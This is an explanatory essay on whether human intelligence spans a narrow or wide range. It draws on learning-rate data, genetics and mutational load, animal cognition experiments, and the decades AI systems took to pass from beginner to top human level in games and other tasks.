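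The comparison isn't a fair test of learning speed, because M had already spent three years discussing mathematics with Skycak every weekend, and Skycak chose him as an extreme case. Two of the five students in the class also scored 5, the highest possible mark, so the exam can't measure how far ahead of them M was. Still, a good memory for new material would help anyone who studies a subject for years, and the model of learning rates doesn't include forgetting.

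The way the software counts attempts can also hide differences. It counts one attempt for a student who gets a question right immediately, and one for a student who makes three mistakes and reads every hint. The second student has had much more teaching and has probably spent more time. If both then improve by 0.1 log-odds, they have the same learning rate per attempt but probably different rates per minute.

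### Time to mastery

Researchers disagreed about learning speed long before they had this kind of software. Benjamin Bloom, an American educational psychologist, promoted mastery learning, in which students must show that they understand one unit before starting the next, and those who can't yet do so get more time and help. In *Human Characteristics and School Learning* (1976), he claimed that "most students become very similar" in their rate of learning under favourable conditions. He reasoned that much of the difference between fast and slow students comes from gaps in what they already know, which mastery learning fills before they accumulate.

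Koedinger and colleagues point out that Bloom showed that his teaching method worked, but did not show that it made students learn at the same speed. They note that a US National Academy of Sciences report also gave no evidence for its claim that able students learn faster.

Marshall Arlin examined the question in two 1984 papers on mastery learning. According to Simpson and colleagues, early analyses like his found substantial differences in learning rate. In a review that year of research on the time children need to learn, Maribeth Gettinger also treated these differences as large enough to matter in the classroom. She and Mary Alice White had reported in 1979 that the time a child needed to learn new material predicted school achievement better than IQ did.

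If the differences persist, a teacher who wants everyone to reach the same standard has to give some students much more time than others. The fast students then have to wait or work on something else.

These results conflict with the idea that everyone learns at the same speed, but not with the records from teaching software. Time to mastery depends on both starting knowledge and learning rate. In the software data, a student at the lower quartile of starting knowledge needed 3.6 times as many attempts as one at the upper quartile (13.1 ÷ 3.7), so large differences in time to mastery are expected. The two kinds of study differ only on the cause, which may not matter much to a teacher planning next week's lessons, because the slower students need the extra time either way.

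Some of the clearest evidence about learning speed comes from material that is new to everyone. In *Learning Efficiency*, Christopher Zerr and colleagues (2018) asked adults to learn word pairs in an unfamiliar foreign language. People differed in how quickly they learned, and the differences remained when the researchers retested some of them three years later. The faster learners also remembered more after a delay, despite studying for less time. Earlier practice with the words can't explain these differences, but earlier practice at memorising might. One would also expect large differences with word pairs, because people have to learn them by rote.

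### Learning speed and *g*

If people differ in a general ability to learn, faster learners should also score higher on the general factor, *g*. But in *The Ability to Learn* (1946), Herbert Woodrow reported that people's improvement with practice on one task had little relation to their improvement on other tasks or to their intelligence scores. He concluded that intelligence is not the same as the ability to learn.

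There is a statistical problem with measuring learning by subtracting an early score from a later one. If the two scores have equal variance, the reliability of the gain is

$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{\bar r - r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reliability of the two tests and $r_{12}$ is the correlation between them. Suppose that both tests have a respectable reliability of 0.8 and correlate at 0.7. The reliability of the gain is then only 0.33. Even if the true correlation between learning and *g* were 0.5, and the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.9, researchers would see a correlation of about 0.27 ($0.5 \times \sqrt{0.33 \times 0.9}$). As with the flanker task, the subtraction hides real differences between people.

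Able people may also start with higher scores and have less room to improve. Their gains would then look small even if they learned quickly, which would lower the correlation further.

Later studies found that people with higher *g* tend to be better at learning new, arbitrary associations. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2009) tested 169 adolescents and found that this kind of learning predicted *g* even after they accounted for working memory and processing speed.

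This is good evidence that people differ in learning ability, but it can't show how much they differ. A correlation depends on whether the same people score higher on both measures, not on how much higher they score. If the fastest learner in the world were only 1% faster than the slowest, learning speed could still correlate perfectly with *g*.

### Less unequal, but not equal

Barnett's original claim, that people learn at roughly equal rates, is therefore too strong. People differ reliably in how fast they learn word pairs, and learning ability correlates with *g*. Even the analysis that found the smallest differences in learning rate implies a ratio of about 2.6 at Wechsler's cut-off.

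The evidence doesn't support the idea that most people could learn anything either. Koedinger and colleagues write that, with good conditions and enough practice, "anyone can learn anything they want". But their students had already met the requirements for their courses, and mastery meant getting 80% of questions on one skill right. The study didn't test work like proving a new theorem. Koedinger's university announced the study in an article called *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, which goes even further beyond the evidence, because the data contain too few answers from most students to rule out a few very fast learners.

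Barnett's weaker claim, that learning rates are less unequal than performance, holds up better. In the software data, starting knowledge had a standard deviation of 0.65 log-odds. If it follows a bell curve, then among 1,000 students ranked from least to most knowledgeable, the 999th has about 42 times the 2nd's odds of getting the first question right. The corresponding ratio for learning rates is between 2.6 and 11, which is smaller even at the highest estimate.

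That comparison assumes the 42-fold gap comes from what students knew before the lesson. If much of it comes from how much they understood during the lesson, it is partly a difference in learning speed, and Barnett's weaker claim would be true only of the practice afterwards.

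## Do similar brains mean a narrow range?

Barnett expected people to learn at similar speeds because he thinks of human brains as almost identical machines. The same idea lies behind Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts Einstein beside the village idiot. The argument is that all humans share one brain design, so their minds must lie close together on the scale of intelligence. Evolutionary biology gives good reasons to think that people do share one design, but the same design can still produce very different results.

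### Why everyone has the same parts

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides use sexual reproduction to explain how there can be a universal human nature when everyone's genes are different. A complex organ such as the womb needs hundreds or thousands of genes to work together, and a child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. If the genes for a complex organ differed from person to person, most children would get an incomplete set.

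Suppose a mechanism in the brain works only in people who carry all of 50 particular genes, and that 90% of people carry each one. If the genes mix at random, the mechanism works in only about 0.5% of people (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If 99% of people carry each gene, it works in about 61%. Natural selection can do little to preserve a mechanism that children almost never inherit intact, so a complex mechanism lasts only if almost everyone has all the genes for it.

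The different organs of men and women fit this pattern. Everyone carries the genes for building both sets, and a single gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. In principle, another switch could turn on a special kind of mind in a few people, but everyone else would have to carry the genes for building it too. Tooby and Cosmides expect such switches to be rare.

Healthy people of the same sex and age should all have the same complex mental organs, but an organ can work better in one person than in another. Tooby and Cosmides point out that stomachs differ in size, shape and acidity, and they expect similar differences in verbal skills, talents and memory. They compare people to identical brains that each have 10,000 microscopic lesions, plus a few larger ones, in random places.

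They don't estimate how much these lesions affect what people can do, but they expect inherited differences to be largest in traits that matter least for survival and reproduction. If they are right, people could differ much more in abstract mathematics, which few of their ancestors needed, than in eyesight.

### The rocket cars

In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace explains why she doubts that similar brains mean fast progress in AI. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look basically the same, though some do a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car slightly slower than the slowest of these might think it will soon keep up with the best.

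But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank. An engineer could repair it in an afternoon, because someone has already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. The home-made car is slow because nobody has done that design work, which Grace thinks could take two centuries. Similarly, the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design as everyone else, rather than a better design.

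Grace's extreme example is a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed dead people long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon surpass living people. A reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed, but replied that unintelligent and intelligent brains also differ in important ways that aren't visible in their structure.

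She also explains why some brains would work worse than others in every generation. Every child has some mutations that neither parent had, and some of these harm the brain. Natural selection removes them slowly, because people who carry them have slightly fewer children on average. Biologists call the stock of slightly harmful gene variants that each person carries the mutational load.

Suppose that every child gets one new mutation that harms the brain, and that each such mutation reduces the number of children its carriers have by 1%. The average number of these mutations per person then settles at 100 (1 ÷ 0.01), where selection removes them as fast as new ones arise. The count varies by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 100). Among a thousand people, the second-lowest count would be about 71 and the second-highest about 129. If each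 mutation reduced the number of children by 4% instead, the average would be 25 and the standard deviation 5.

The spread of human intelligence depends on how often mutations arise, how much harm each one does and how strongly selection acts against them. People would differ just as much whether the next improvement to the brain was easy or almost impossible to design, so their differences are very weak evidence about how hard it is to improve intelligence. The one exception Grace allows is if the harm from a single mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter person.

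### Broken parts

Barnett borrowed this explanation to account for the differences in learning ability that he did accept. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, he imagines breaking a different part in each of 100 identical widget-making machines. Some machines stop completely, some slow down, some fail now and then, and others keep working because the part wasn't important. On this view, a person who can't learn calculus despite trying hard has a broken part, and so does someone whose mind wanders in lectures.

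Barnett expects that people with no broken parts would learn almost equally fast, but concedes that no such people exist, which makes his prediction hard to test. The concession also doesn't fit well with his remark that the brightest people are the ones who can use the full capacity of their brains. With the invented figures above, someone with no harmful mutations would be ten standard deviations below the average number, and the person with the fewest out of eight billion would still have more than 40.

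Scott Alexander, who likes to explain things by mutational load, thought it left too much unexplained here. He asked in Slate Star Codex whether, whatever makes people different, the gap between a mouse and an average person isn't still immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

He is right that the argument about broken parts doesn't answer this, because it explains why people differ but not by how much. Grace needed only that explanation to block the inference about AI. To get a wide human range as well, Alexander combined the mutations with a second assumption, that humans are far above all other animals. On his imaginary "Zoological IQ", a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200. Mutations could then pull the average person down to 100 and the village idiot to 50, and both would still be far ahead of the chimpanzee.

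On those numbers, people would fill three quarters of the range between zero and Einstein. But the numbers are made up, and testing whether they are realistic requires a measure that applies to both people and animals.

### Brain volume

Alexander compared brain volumes. In a sample of 46 American men of European descent, they ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. He concluded that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's.

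This slightly overstates the human range. The largest and smallest brains among the men differed by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest was 550 to 775 cubic centimetres larger than the chimpanzees'. The largest man's brain was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest man's, which was 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimpanzee's. But 46 men are too few to include many extreme cases. If brain volumes follow a bell curve, the sample implies a standard deviation of about 100 cubic centimetres. Among a thousand men ranked from smallest brain to largest, the 999th would then have a brain about 1.6 times as large as the 2nd man's.

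Brain volume is also a poor stand-in for intelligence. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* describes an analysis of 24 studies that put their correlation at 0.33 and a later analysis of 148 samples that put it at 0.24. Part of the drop may be due to publication bias, because researchers reported strong correlations more often than weak ones.

A single large study avoids that problem. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used data from a British health study on 18,426 people aged 44 to 81 who had both a brain scan and at least one mental test. The correlation in this sample was 0.276, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of the field. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, which combined the published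 studies in many ways, found similar correlations of 0.24 before correction and 0.29 after.

A correlation of 0.276 means brain volume predicts about 8% of the variance in test scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 4 IQ points higher on average. Among people with the same brain volume, the standard deviation of IQ would still be about 14.4 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. Men have larger brains than women on average, but the average intelligence of men and women differs little or not at all.

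The relationship between brain volume and test scores among people can't be extended to other species. A typical chimpanzee's brain volume is almost nine human standard deviations below the human average. At 4 IQ points per standard deviation, a chimpanzee would have an IQ of about 64, but most people with that score can hold a conversation, which chimpanzees can't do. Chimpanzees differ from people in much more than brain size.

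Alexander argued that most mutations that harm the brain probably make it less efficient without making it smaller, so differences in volume would understate differences in ability. He didn't know whether this effect was big enough to make the gap between Einstein and the average person as large as the gap between the average person and a mouse.

### What the genes show

Genetic studies can test whether the differences between people come from many small faults in a shared design. The physicist Stephen Hsu notes in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) that two people's genomes differ at about one site in 1,000, while a person's and a chimpanzee's differ at about one in 100, or ten times as many. Most of these differences probably have no effect on the brain.

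Studies of relatives give some evidence for many small genetic effects. Hsu reports that IQ scores correlate at 0.77 for identical twins who grew up apart and at 0.38 for ordinary siblings who grew up apart. Siblings share about half of the genetic differences between people, so their correlation should be about half as large if the effects of genes simply add up. However, these figures come from only 87 pairs of twins and 144 pairs of siblings, and studies of people who grew up in poverty or without much schooling can give much lower estimates of the influence of genes.

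Researchers have also looked for the genes directly. If only a few genes caused the differences in test scores, each would have to change IQ by many points. In a 2014 Nautilus article, Hsu reported that a study of more than 100,000 people had found no variant that changed IQ by even one point, although larger effects would have been easier to find. He concluded that thousands of variants must affect IQ.

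*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, a study of 485,930 adults, identified eight genes in which rare variants have a large effect on mental ability. Some of these genes are also involved in disorders of brain development. The effects of rare and common variants appeared to add together, as expected if people carry a few variants that do more harm and many that each do a little.

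The rare variants can't explain much of the ordinary spread, because so few people have them. If one person in 10,000 had a variant that lowered IQ by 10 points, that variant would account for about 0.004% of the variance in the population, even though it would matter a great deal to the people who had it.

The rare variants support Grace's account in another way. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, a study of children and parents in Britain, examines mutations that stop a gene from working. The more strongly natural selection has acted against such mutations in a gene, the more they lower people's scores on a test of fluid intelligence. We would expect this if selection were removing mutations that damage the brain. But it doesn't show that selection removes them *because* they lower intelligence, since a broken gene can also harm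 health or fertility.

The common variants fit the account less well. In a simple model of the balance between mutation and selection, the share $q$ of gene copies that carry a harmful mutation is

$$q \approx \frac{u}{s}$$

where $u$ is the chance that the mutation arises in one copy in one generation, and $s$ is the proportion by which it reduces the number of children its carriers have. For a change at one site in the genome, $u$ is roughly one in 100 million. If the mutation reduces the number of children by 0.1%, only about one copy in 100,000 will carry it. Hsu thinks that many of the variants that matter for intelligence are present in 10% to 20% of copies. Selection must therefore be acting on them very weakly, if at all, or it must be keeping them common for some other reason.

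Tooby and Cosmides suggest that parasites are one such reason. Parasites adapt to the proteins common among their hosts, so people with unusual proteins resist them better, and this keeps many versions of a gene in the population. They compare people to houses with the same layout but different materials. Termites that eat a wooden house can't eat the brick one next door, although the people inside would hardly notice the difference. Some differences in mental ability could then be a side effect of resistance to disease. Grace's conclusion would still hold, because differences that arose this way are no better evidence of how hard it is to improve a brain than differences from harmful mutations are.

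### A hundred standard deviations

If thousands of variants each have a small effect, no living person comes close to having all the favourable ones. Hsu tried to estimate how intelligent such a person would be. Suppose that $N$ variants affect intelligence equally and that their effects add up. Chance gives some people more favourable variants than others, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}$. A person with every favourable variant would have roughly $N$ more than average, so the distance above the average, in standard deviations, is

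$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{N}$$

Hsu estimates that $N$ is about 10,000, which gives 100 standard deviations. In Nautilus he translated this into an IQ of more than 1,000. For comparison, he puts the mathematician John von Neumann at perhaps six standard deviations above average.

The formula leaves out how common the variants are. In another calculation, Hsu assumes that the unfavourable version of each variant is present 10% of the time. The average person then has 1,000 unfavourable versions, with a standard deviation of about 32. Replacing all of them would raise intelligence by 1,000 ÷ 32, or about 32 standard deviations, a third of the headline figure. The estimate is lower still if some variants have larger effects than others, because the largest ones account for most of the spread between people but only a small part of the total gain. If effect sizes follow an exponential distribution,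 the estimate falls to about 22 standard deviations.

The estimate of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared pairs of people to see whether those with more different test scores also had more genetic differences. He found about 40 extra differences per standard deviation, but any two people in his sample differed at about 261,000 of the sites he checked, give or take 1,500. Averaging over several thousand people reduced this noise to between 50 and 100 differences, which was still larger than the effect. He therefore treats the result as a rough upper limit. If the true number were 2,500, the estimate in standard deviations would be half as large.

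Hsu's strongest evidence that such large changes are possible comes from breeding. In an experiment that has run for more than 100 generations, plant breeders selected one strain of maize for high oil content and another for low. The two strains now differ in oil content by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Because they were bred in opposite directions, the high-oil strain moved only part of that distance from its starting point. In another example, wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day.

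A bigger problem is the assumption that the effects keep adding up. Hsu has a good argument that they do among people alive today. If two variants are both rare, few people have both, so any interaction between them hardly affects the differences between people. But someone with thousands of changes at once would be unlike anyone researchers have studied. Repairing a rocket car's fuel tank may double its speed, and so may repairing its engine, but once everything works, the car can go no faster than its design allows.

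The same calculation fails badly for height. Hsu found about as many variants for height as for intelligence, and the standard deviation of men's height is about 7 centimetres. A hundred standard deviations would make a man 7 metres taller than average, and even 22 would make him about 3.3 metres tall. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Nobody knows where similar physical limits lie for the brain.

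Hsu concedes that an IQ of 1,000 may not mean anything, since IQ scores only rank people against one another. We couldn't infer from the number of standard deviations which problems such a person could solve.

Still, if even 12 of the calculated hundred standard deviations were possible, the best version of the human brain would be twice as far above average as von Neumann, with no new parts. A shared design would then allow a much wider range than people actually cover.

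### Design, performance and effort

Yudkowsky's claim is well supported if he means that healthy people's brains have the same complex parts. But two brains can be much alike in design and still differ greatly in ability, as Bostrom's comparison of Witten with a bonobo illustrates.

A shared design hardly limits how much two people can differ in performance. AI Impacts gives the example of runners, whose bodies are nearly identical in design even though the best are far better than the worst. A small physical difference can have a large effect, just as cutting one fuel line can stop a rocket car that was running at top speed.

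How hard it is to build a better mind depends on why the weaker one is weak. One of Grace's readers suggested that computers could quickly become better versions of the same design, as a broken car does after a repair. Grace replied that the most advanced AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that if many people are working hard on it, it would be strange for them to have a good design but only broken copies. This is a reasonable expectation, but it can fail, because programmers do find serious bugs in their work. They can also improve a system by running the same design on more computing power.

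AI Impacts suggests looking for human evidence on that last possibility. If people became much smarter by using more energy to think, scaling up a machine might work well too. Brain volume is the closest thing to a test, and the gain looks small, at about 4 IQ points for a brain that is 8% larger. Even that estimate may be too high, because whatever makes some people's brains larger, such as good nutrition in childhood, may also improve their test scores in other ways.

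## How do human differences compare with the gap to other animals?

Yudkowsky's line includes mice, chimpanzees and people, and brain volume is a poor guide to how far apart to place them. Comparing their abilities requires a task that both animals and people can attempt. Psychologists have long used the oddity problem for this. An animal sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs from the other two.

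### Picking the odd one out

A reader in an online discussion of the human range summarized an oddity experiment from the 1960s, apparently *Solution of dimension abstracted oddity as a function of species, experience, and intelligence* by Strong, Drash and Hedges (1968). According to this second-hand summary, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, four- to six-year-old children 760, and the best humans 138. The reader concluded that the gap between the best and worst humans is about as large as the gap between the worst humans and monkeys.

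That is true of the differences between the figures, but the gap among people looks much larger as a ratio. It looks larger still if the trials are converted into speeds, by working out how many such tasks each group could learn in 1,000 trials:

| Groups compared | Difference in trials | Ratio of trials | Difference in tasks learned per 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and children | 710 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
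| Chimpanzees and children | 550 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Children and the best humans | 622 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The gaps are about equal when measured by the number of trials, which would matter to someone paying for the training. Speed is a closer match to learning ability, and by that measure the children were much nearer to the monkeys than to the best humans.

The children probably weren't the weakest human learners, though, and most of them would do far better at twenty. Comparing them with the best humans therefore mixes differences in age with differences between people of the same age.

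The number of trials also depends heavily on the version of the task. In *Oddity learning in the squirrel monkey*, Charles Noble and Roger Thomas trained four monkeys on a simple version, which all of them learned within 61 trials. Three of them then learned a more complex version in a median of 800 trials, about 13 times as many. That ratio is larger than the one between the monkeys and the best humans in the 1960s figures (10.7).

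Trial counts from different experiments can even put apes ahead of children. *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in squirrel monkeys* (Thomas and Frost, 1983) describes a 1961 experiment by Irwin Bernstein in which apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys needed 940 to 2,060. The other study reported 760 for children. The apes probably came out ahead because the tasks, the standard for success or the animals' earlier training differed.

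Thomas and Frost trained four squirrel monkeys, using new objects on almost every trial so that the monkeys couldn't memorise which object hid the food. On the easiest version, the monkeys needed 970 trials on average. Noble and Thomas (1985), in *Oddity and dimension-abstracted oddity (DAO) in humans*, gave the same kinds of problem to 60 college students, who saw pictures of three objects and pressed the one they thought was correct. Nobody told the students the rule, but a green light came on when they were right. On the easiest version, the median student needed 9.5 trials, about a hundredth of the monkeys' average.

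Most of that hundredfold gap isn't evidence of a difference in learning speed. Students had to get nine of ten answers right, while monkeys had to get 36 of 40 right in one session. The monkeys' standard takes at least 40 trials to meet, so if the students had faced it too, the ratio could not have been more than about 24. Also, 22 of the 60 students got their first nine answers right, so they had hardly anything to learn. They had probably met odd-one-out puzzles as children.

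In the hardest version, the three objects might be a small red ball, a large green ball and a medium-sized blue block. All three differ in colour and size, so only shape shows that the block is the odd one out. The median student needed 23.5 trials, and three of the ten students who tried it still hadn't succeeded after 65. Those three needed at least 2.8 times as many trials as the median student, even though all ten had been admitted to a university.

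Monkeys differ from one another too. On the easiest version of the task, the slowest of Thomas and Frost's four monkeys needed 1,200 trials and the fastest needed 520, a ratio of 2.3. Diagrams that show several points for humans but only one for each other species leave out these differences.

### Senses, motives and kinds of learning

Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, argued that learning speed may be impossible to compare fairly across species. An animal may do badly because it can't see the difference between the objects, can't easily grasp them or isn't hungry. In his later work on oddity tasks, students learned one of the harder versions slightly more slowly than another, while squirrel monkeys found that version easier. The monkeys see colours differently from most people, and Noble and Thomas thought this could explain the reversal.

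Thomas proposed recording which kinds of learning an animal is capable of in suitable circumstances. He arranged eight kinds in order, from getting used to a repeated stimulus up to learning concepts that combine several logical conditions. This scale gives only a rank order, and it would be of little use for measuring differences among people, since most healthy adults would probably reach the same level.

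An animal's rank can rise when researchers improve the test. In 1980 Thomas knew of no conclusive evidence that any non-primate could grasp the idea of oddity. The rats, canaries and cats in earlier experiments might instead have learned which particular objects to choose. Five years later, Noble and Thomas cited an experiment that seemed to show clearly that pigeons could grasp the idea.

Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, defended comparisons between distantly related species, partly against the objection that each species has its own ways of learning, adapted to its way of life. He also proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and that language sets people apart. If he was right, the mouse and the chimpanzee belong at the same point on Yudkowsky's line. This position is extreme but hard to refute, because an animal's failure on any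 one test may be due to the test rather than the animal's intelligence.

### Toddlers, apes and ravens

Giving each species many tasks reduces the risk that one unsuitable test decides the result. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of hidden food or choosing a useful tool. Others were about the social world, such as copying someone's solution to a problem or using a hint to find a reward.

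Herrmann and colleagues compared children, chimpanzees and orangutans on physical and social tasks. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. The researchers concluded that human children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes, and that these skills appear before children can read or go to school.

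The gap between toddlers and chimpanzees was close to zero on the physical tasks and wide on the social tasks, so a single line can't show both results. But the chimpanzees were much older than the children, with an average age of ten according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. A ten-year-old child would almost certainly beat a ten-year-old chimpanzee on the physical tasks too. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, because a human gave the hints.

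The battery does not distinguish well between nonhuman species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that their results were largely comparable to those of apes. Ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, also did about as well as great apes. Either these tasks need a much smaller brain than expected, or they are too coarse to detect real differences. The battery is therefore better evidence of which skills set young children apart from other animals than of how far apart species are overall.

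### A chimpanzee with a remarkable memory

On at least one task, a chimpanzee seemed to beat people easily. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), Inoue and Matsuzawa tested three mother chimpanzees and their young, including one named Ayumu. Five numerals appeared at scattered positions on a touch screen, and then white squares covered them. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath, and one wrong touch ended the trial.

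According to Science News' *Chimp Champ*, Ayumu and a group of university students both succeeded about 80% of the time when the numerals stayed visible for longer. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eye to scan the screen, the students succeeded 40% of the time and Ayumu nearly 80%. The last touch is forced once the first four are right, so if those four were equally hard, Ayumu made errors on about 5% of them and the students on about 20%. Matsuzawa suggested that Ayumu had something like a photographic memory, which some young children also have and later lose.

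But Ayumu had practised the task over many sessions, and the students had not practised. When psychologists later gave two people practice, their accuracy matched Ayumu's. In another experiment, two trained university students did substantially better than Ayumu. Other researchers agreed that people can do better than the original students but found that chimpanzees can do better still, so the question isn't completely settled.

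The original result is therefore good evidence of current skill but weak evidence of memory ability, because practice can greatly improve a person's memory for digits, as it did Steve Faloon's. The chimpanzees also differed from each other on this task. Ayumu did better than untrained people, but his mother, who had also practised with numerals for years, did worse than he did at the shortest exposures.

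### Light-years beyond other animals

If humans are as far above other animals in intelligence as Alexander suggested, even small relative differences among people are enormous by animal standards. In Slate Star Codex, he compared this with body size, writing that two subspecies of blue whale differ more in size than a bacterium and an elephant do. That may be true in tonnes, but the elephant is more than a billion billion times as heavy as the bacterium, while the larger whale is at most a few times as heavy as the smaller one.

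His figures for brain size relative to body size can be used to see what the suggestion implies. In the usual formula, with both weights in grams, the encephalization quotient is

$$\text{EQ} = \frac{\text{brain weight}}{0.12 \times (\text{body weight})^{2/3}}$$

The denominator is the brain weight expected for a typical mammal of that size. A mouse's brain is half as heavy as expected, a chimpanzee's is 2.5 times as heavy, and a human's is 7.5 times as heavy.

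In the sample of American men, the 999th brain in a thousand was likely to be about 1.6 times as large as the 2nd. If all the men weighed the same and the average man had a quotient of 7.5, theirs would run from about 5.8 to 9.2:

| Step | Difference in quotient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Chimpanzee to the man with the 2nd-smallest brain | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| That man to the man with the 2nd-largest brain | 3.4 | 1.6 |

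The step among humans is the largest of the three when measured by differences, as Alexander's suggestion requires, but the smallest when measured by ratios, as in Yudkowsky's drawing.

The quotient can't be used to decide between them, because it isn't a measure of intelligence. One of Alexander's readers noted that dolphins score about 4, well above chimpanzees, and another noted that baleen whales score less than 2. A man who gains 10% in weight lowers his quotient by about 6% without becoming any less intelligent.

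Alexander admitted that he had no proof of the idea, only a lack of evidence against it, and that he found it shocking. He also offered another explanation for wide gaps between people in games like chess, based more on the tasks than on the distance between species. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of blocks. Perhaps people similarly play chess on a brain that evolved for other things, and the best players have found a way to use more of its power.

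If so, the worst human players are close to a mouse at the bottom of the scale, and the champions are far above them. The same people would differ much less at seeing or climbing, where everyone's brain can use most of its power. Alexander saw a problem with this explanation, because people also seem to differ a lot at driving, which depends mainly on seeing and moving.

### What each generation passes on

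Much of the gap between people and other animals is in what they know. In a year, a teenager can learn mathematics that took many generations to invent. Chimpanzees in some groups also learn skills from one another, such as cracking nuts with stones, but each generation adds little to what it learned from the last.

A simple model can show how large the effect might be. Suppose that every individual discovers one unit of skill in a lifetime, and that each generation passes on a share $r$ of everything it knows. The amount $K$ that a generation knows eventually settles at

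$$K = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

A species that passes on none of its skill stays at 1 unit. One that passes on half reaches 2, one that passes on 90% reaches 10, and one that passes on 99% reaches 100. Individuals in all four species are equally good at discovering things for themselves, yet the species that passes on 99% ends up with fifty times the skill of the one that passes on half.

The gap opens slowly. After ten generations, the species that passes on 99% has 9.6 units and the one that passes on 90% has 6.5. After a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years for humans, they have 63 and 10. An observer arriving then might think the more successful species' brains had improved enormously, although they had not changed.

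Herrmann and colleagues' results fit this account, because the children were furthest ahead in learning from others. A fairly small advantage in social learning could therefore have produced most of the gap we see today. People also became much better at passing on knowledge after they invented writing and schools, without any genetic change. Ayumu's task also depended on human culture, since people invented the numerals and taught them to chimpanzees.

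Culture can also make differences among people look large compared with the gap between people and other animals. Suppose the species that passes on half of its knowledge stands for chimpanzees, at 2 units, and a human society has 100. If one person learns half of what the society knows and another learns 90%, they have 50 and 90 units. The 40 units between them are nearly as many as the 48 between the less skilled person and a chimpanzee. In ratios, though, the more skilled person knows only 1.8 times as much as the less skilled one, who knows 25 times as much as the chimpanzee. This would produce Alexander's pattern even if human brains were not vastly better than other brains.

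The model assumes that individual learning ability never changes, which may be wrong over long periods. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than Bornean ones, which are more solitary. Forss and colleagues suggest that when animals have more chances to learn from one another, natural selection also improves their ability to learn alone. Two species can differ for many other reasons, but if the same thing happened to human ancestors, part of the gap that culture produced is now in people's brains.

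## How long do machines take to pass through the human range?

Comparing people with animals is hard because they differ in their senses, their motives and what earlier generations have taught them. Machines allow a simpler test. In chess, for example, we can count the years between the first program that played as well as a beginner and the first that played better than any human. If Yudkowsky's drawing is right to put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, that number should be small.

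### Decades for games

As part of its case that the human range is wide, AI Impacts measured how long programs took to cross it in several games. Chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800. Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. Draughts (checkers) programs took about forty years to go from challenging a respectable amateur in 1952 to beating the second-highest-rated player in history in 1994.

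The quiz show Jeopardy looks like an exception because AI's fast progress there covered only the top of the human range. AI went from the level of the weaker champions to beating Ken Jennings, the show's most famous champion, in two or three years. AI Impacts guessed that the distance from beginner to champion is at least four times as long as that stretch, which would make the full crossing at least a decade.

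AI Impacts (2020) re-examined chess, Go and draughts and added cases from outside board games. It now estimates that machines took over thirty years to pass through the human range in draughts. The table gives the start and end points for five of the other cases.

| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program rated about 800 | 2006: a program rated 2902, above any human on record | 49 |
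| Go | 1987 or earlier: programs better than beginners | 2017: a program that beat the top-ranked player | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a war game played in real time) | 1998: programs that could beat a new player | 2018: a program that beat a strong professional | about 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012: better than a typical untrained person | 2015: better than a trained person | 3 |
| Spotting diabetic eye disease | 1996: just below specialists | 2016: level with specialists | 20 |

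The estimate for chess depends heavily on the start and finish dates. Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program has the higher rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) therefore uses the date when a program's rating passed the best human's, nine years later. The start date is less certain, since the 1957 rating comes from a diagram in a book that apparently gives no source for it.

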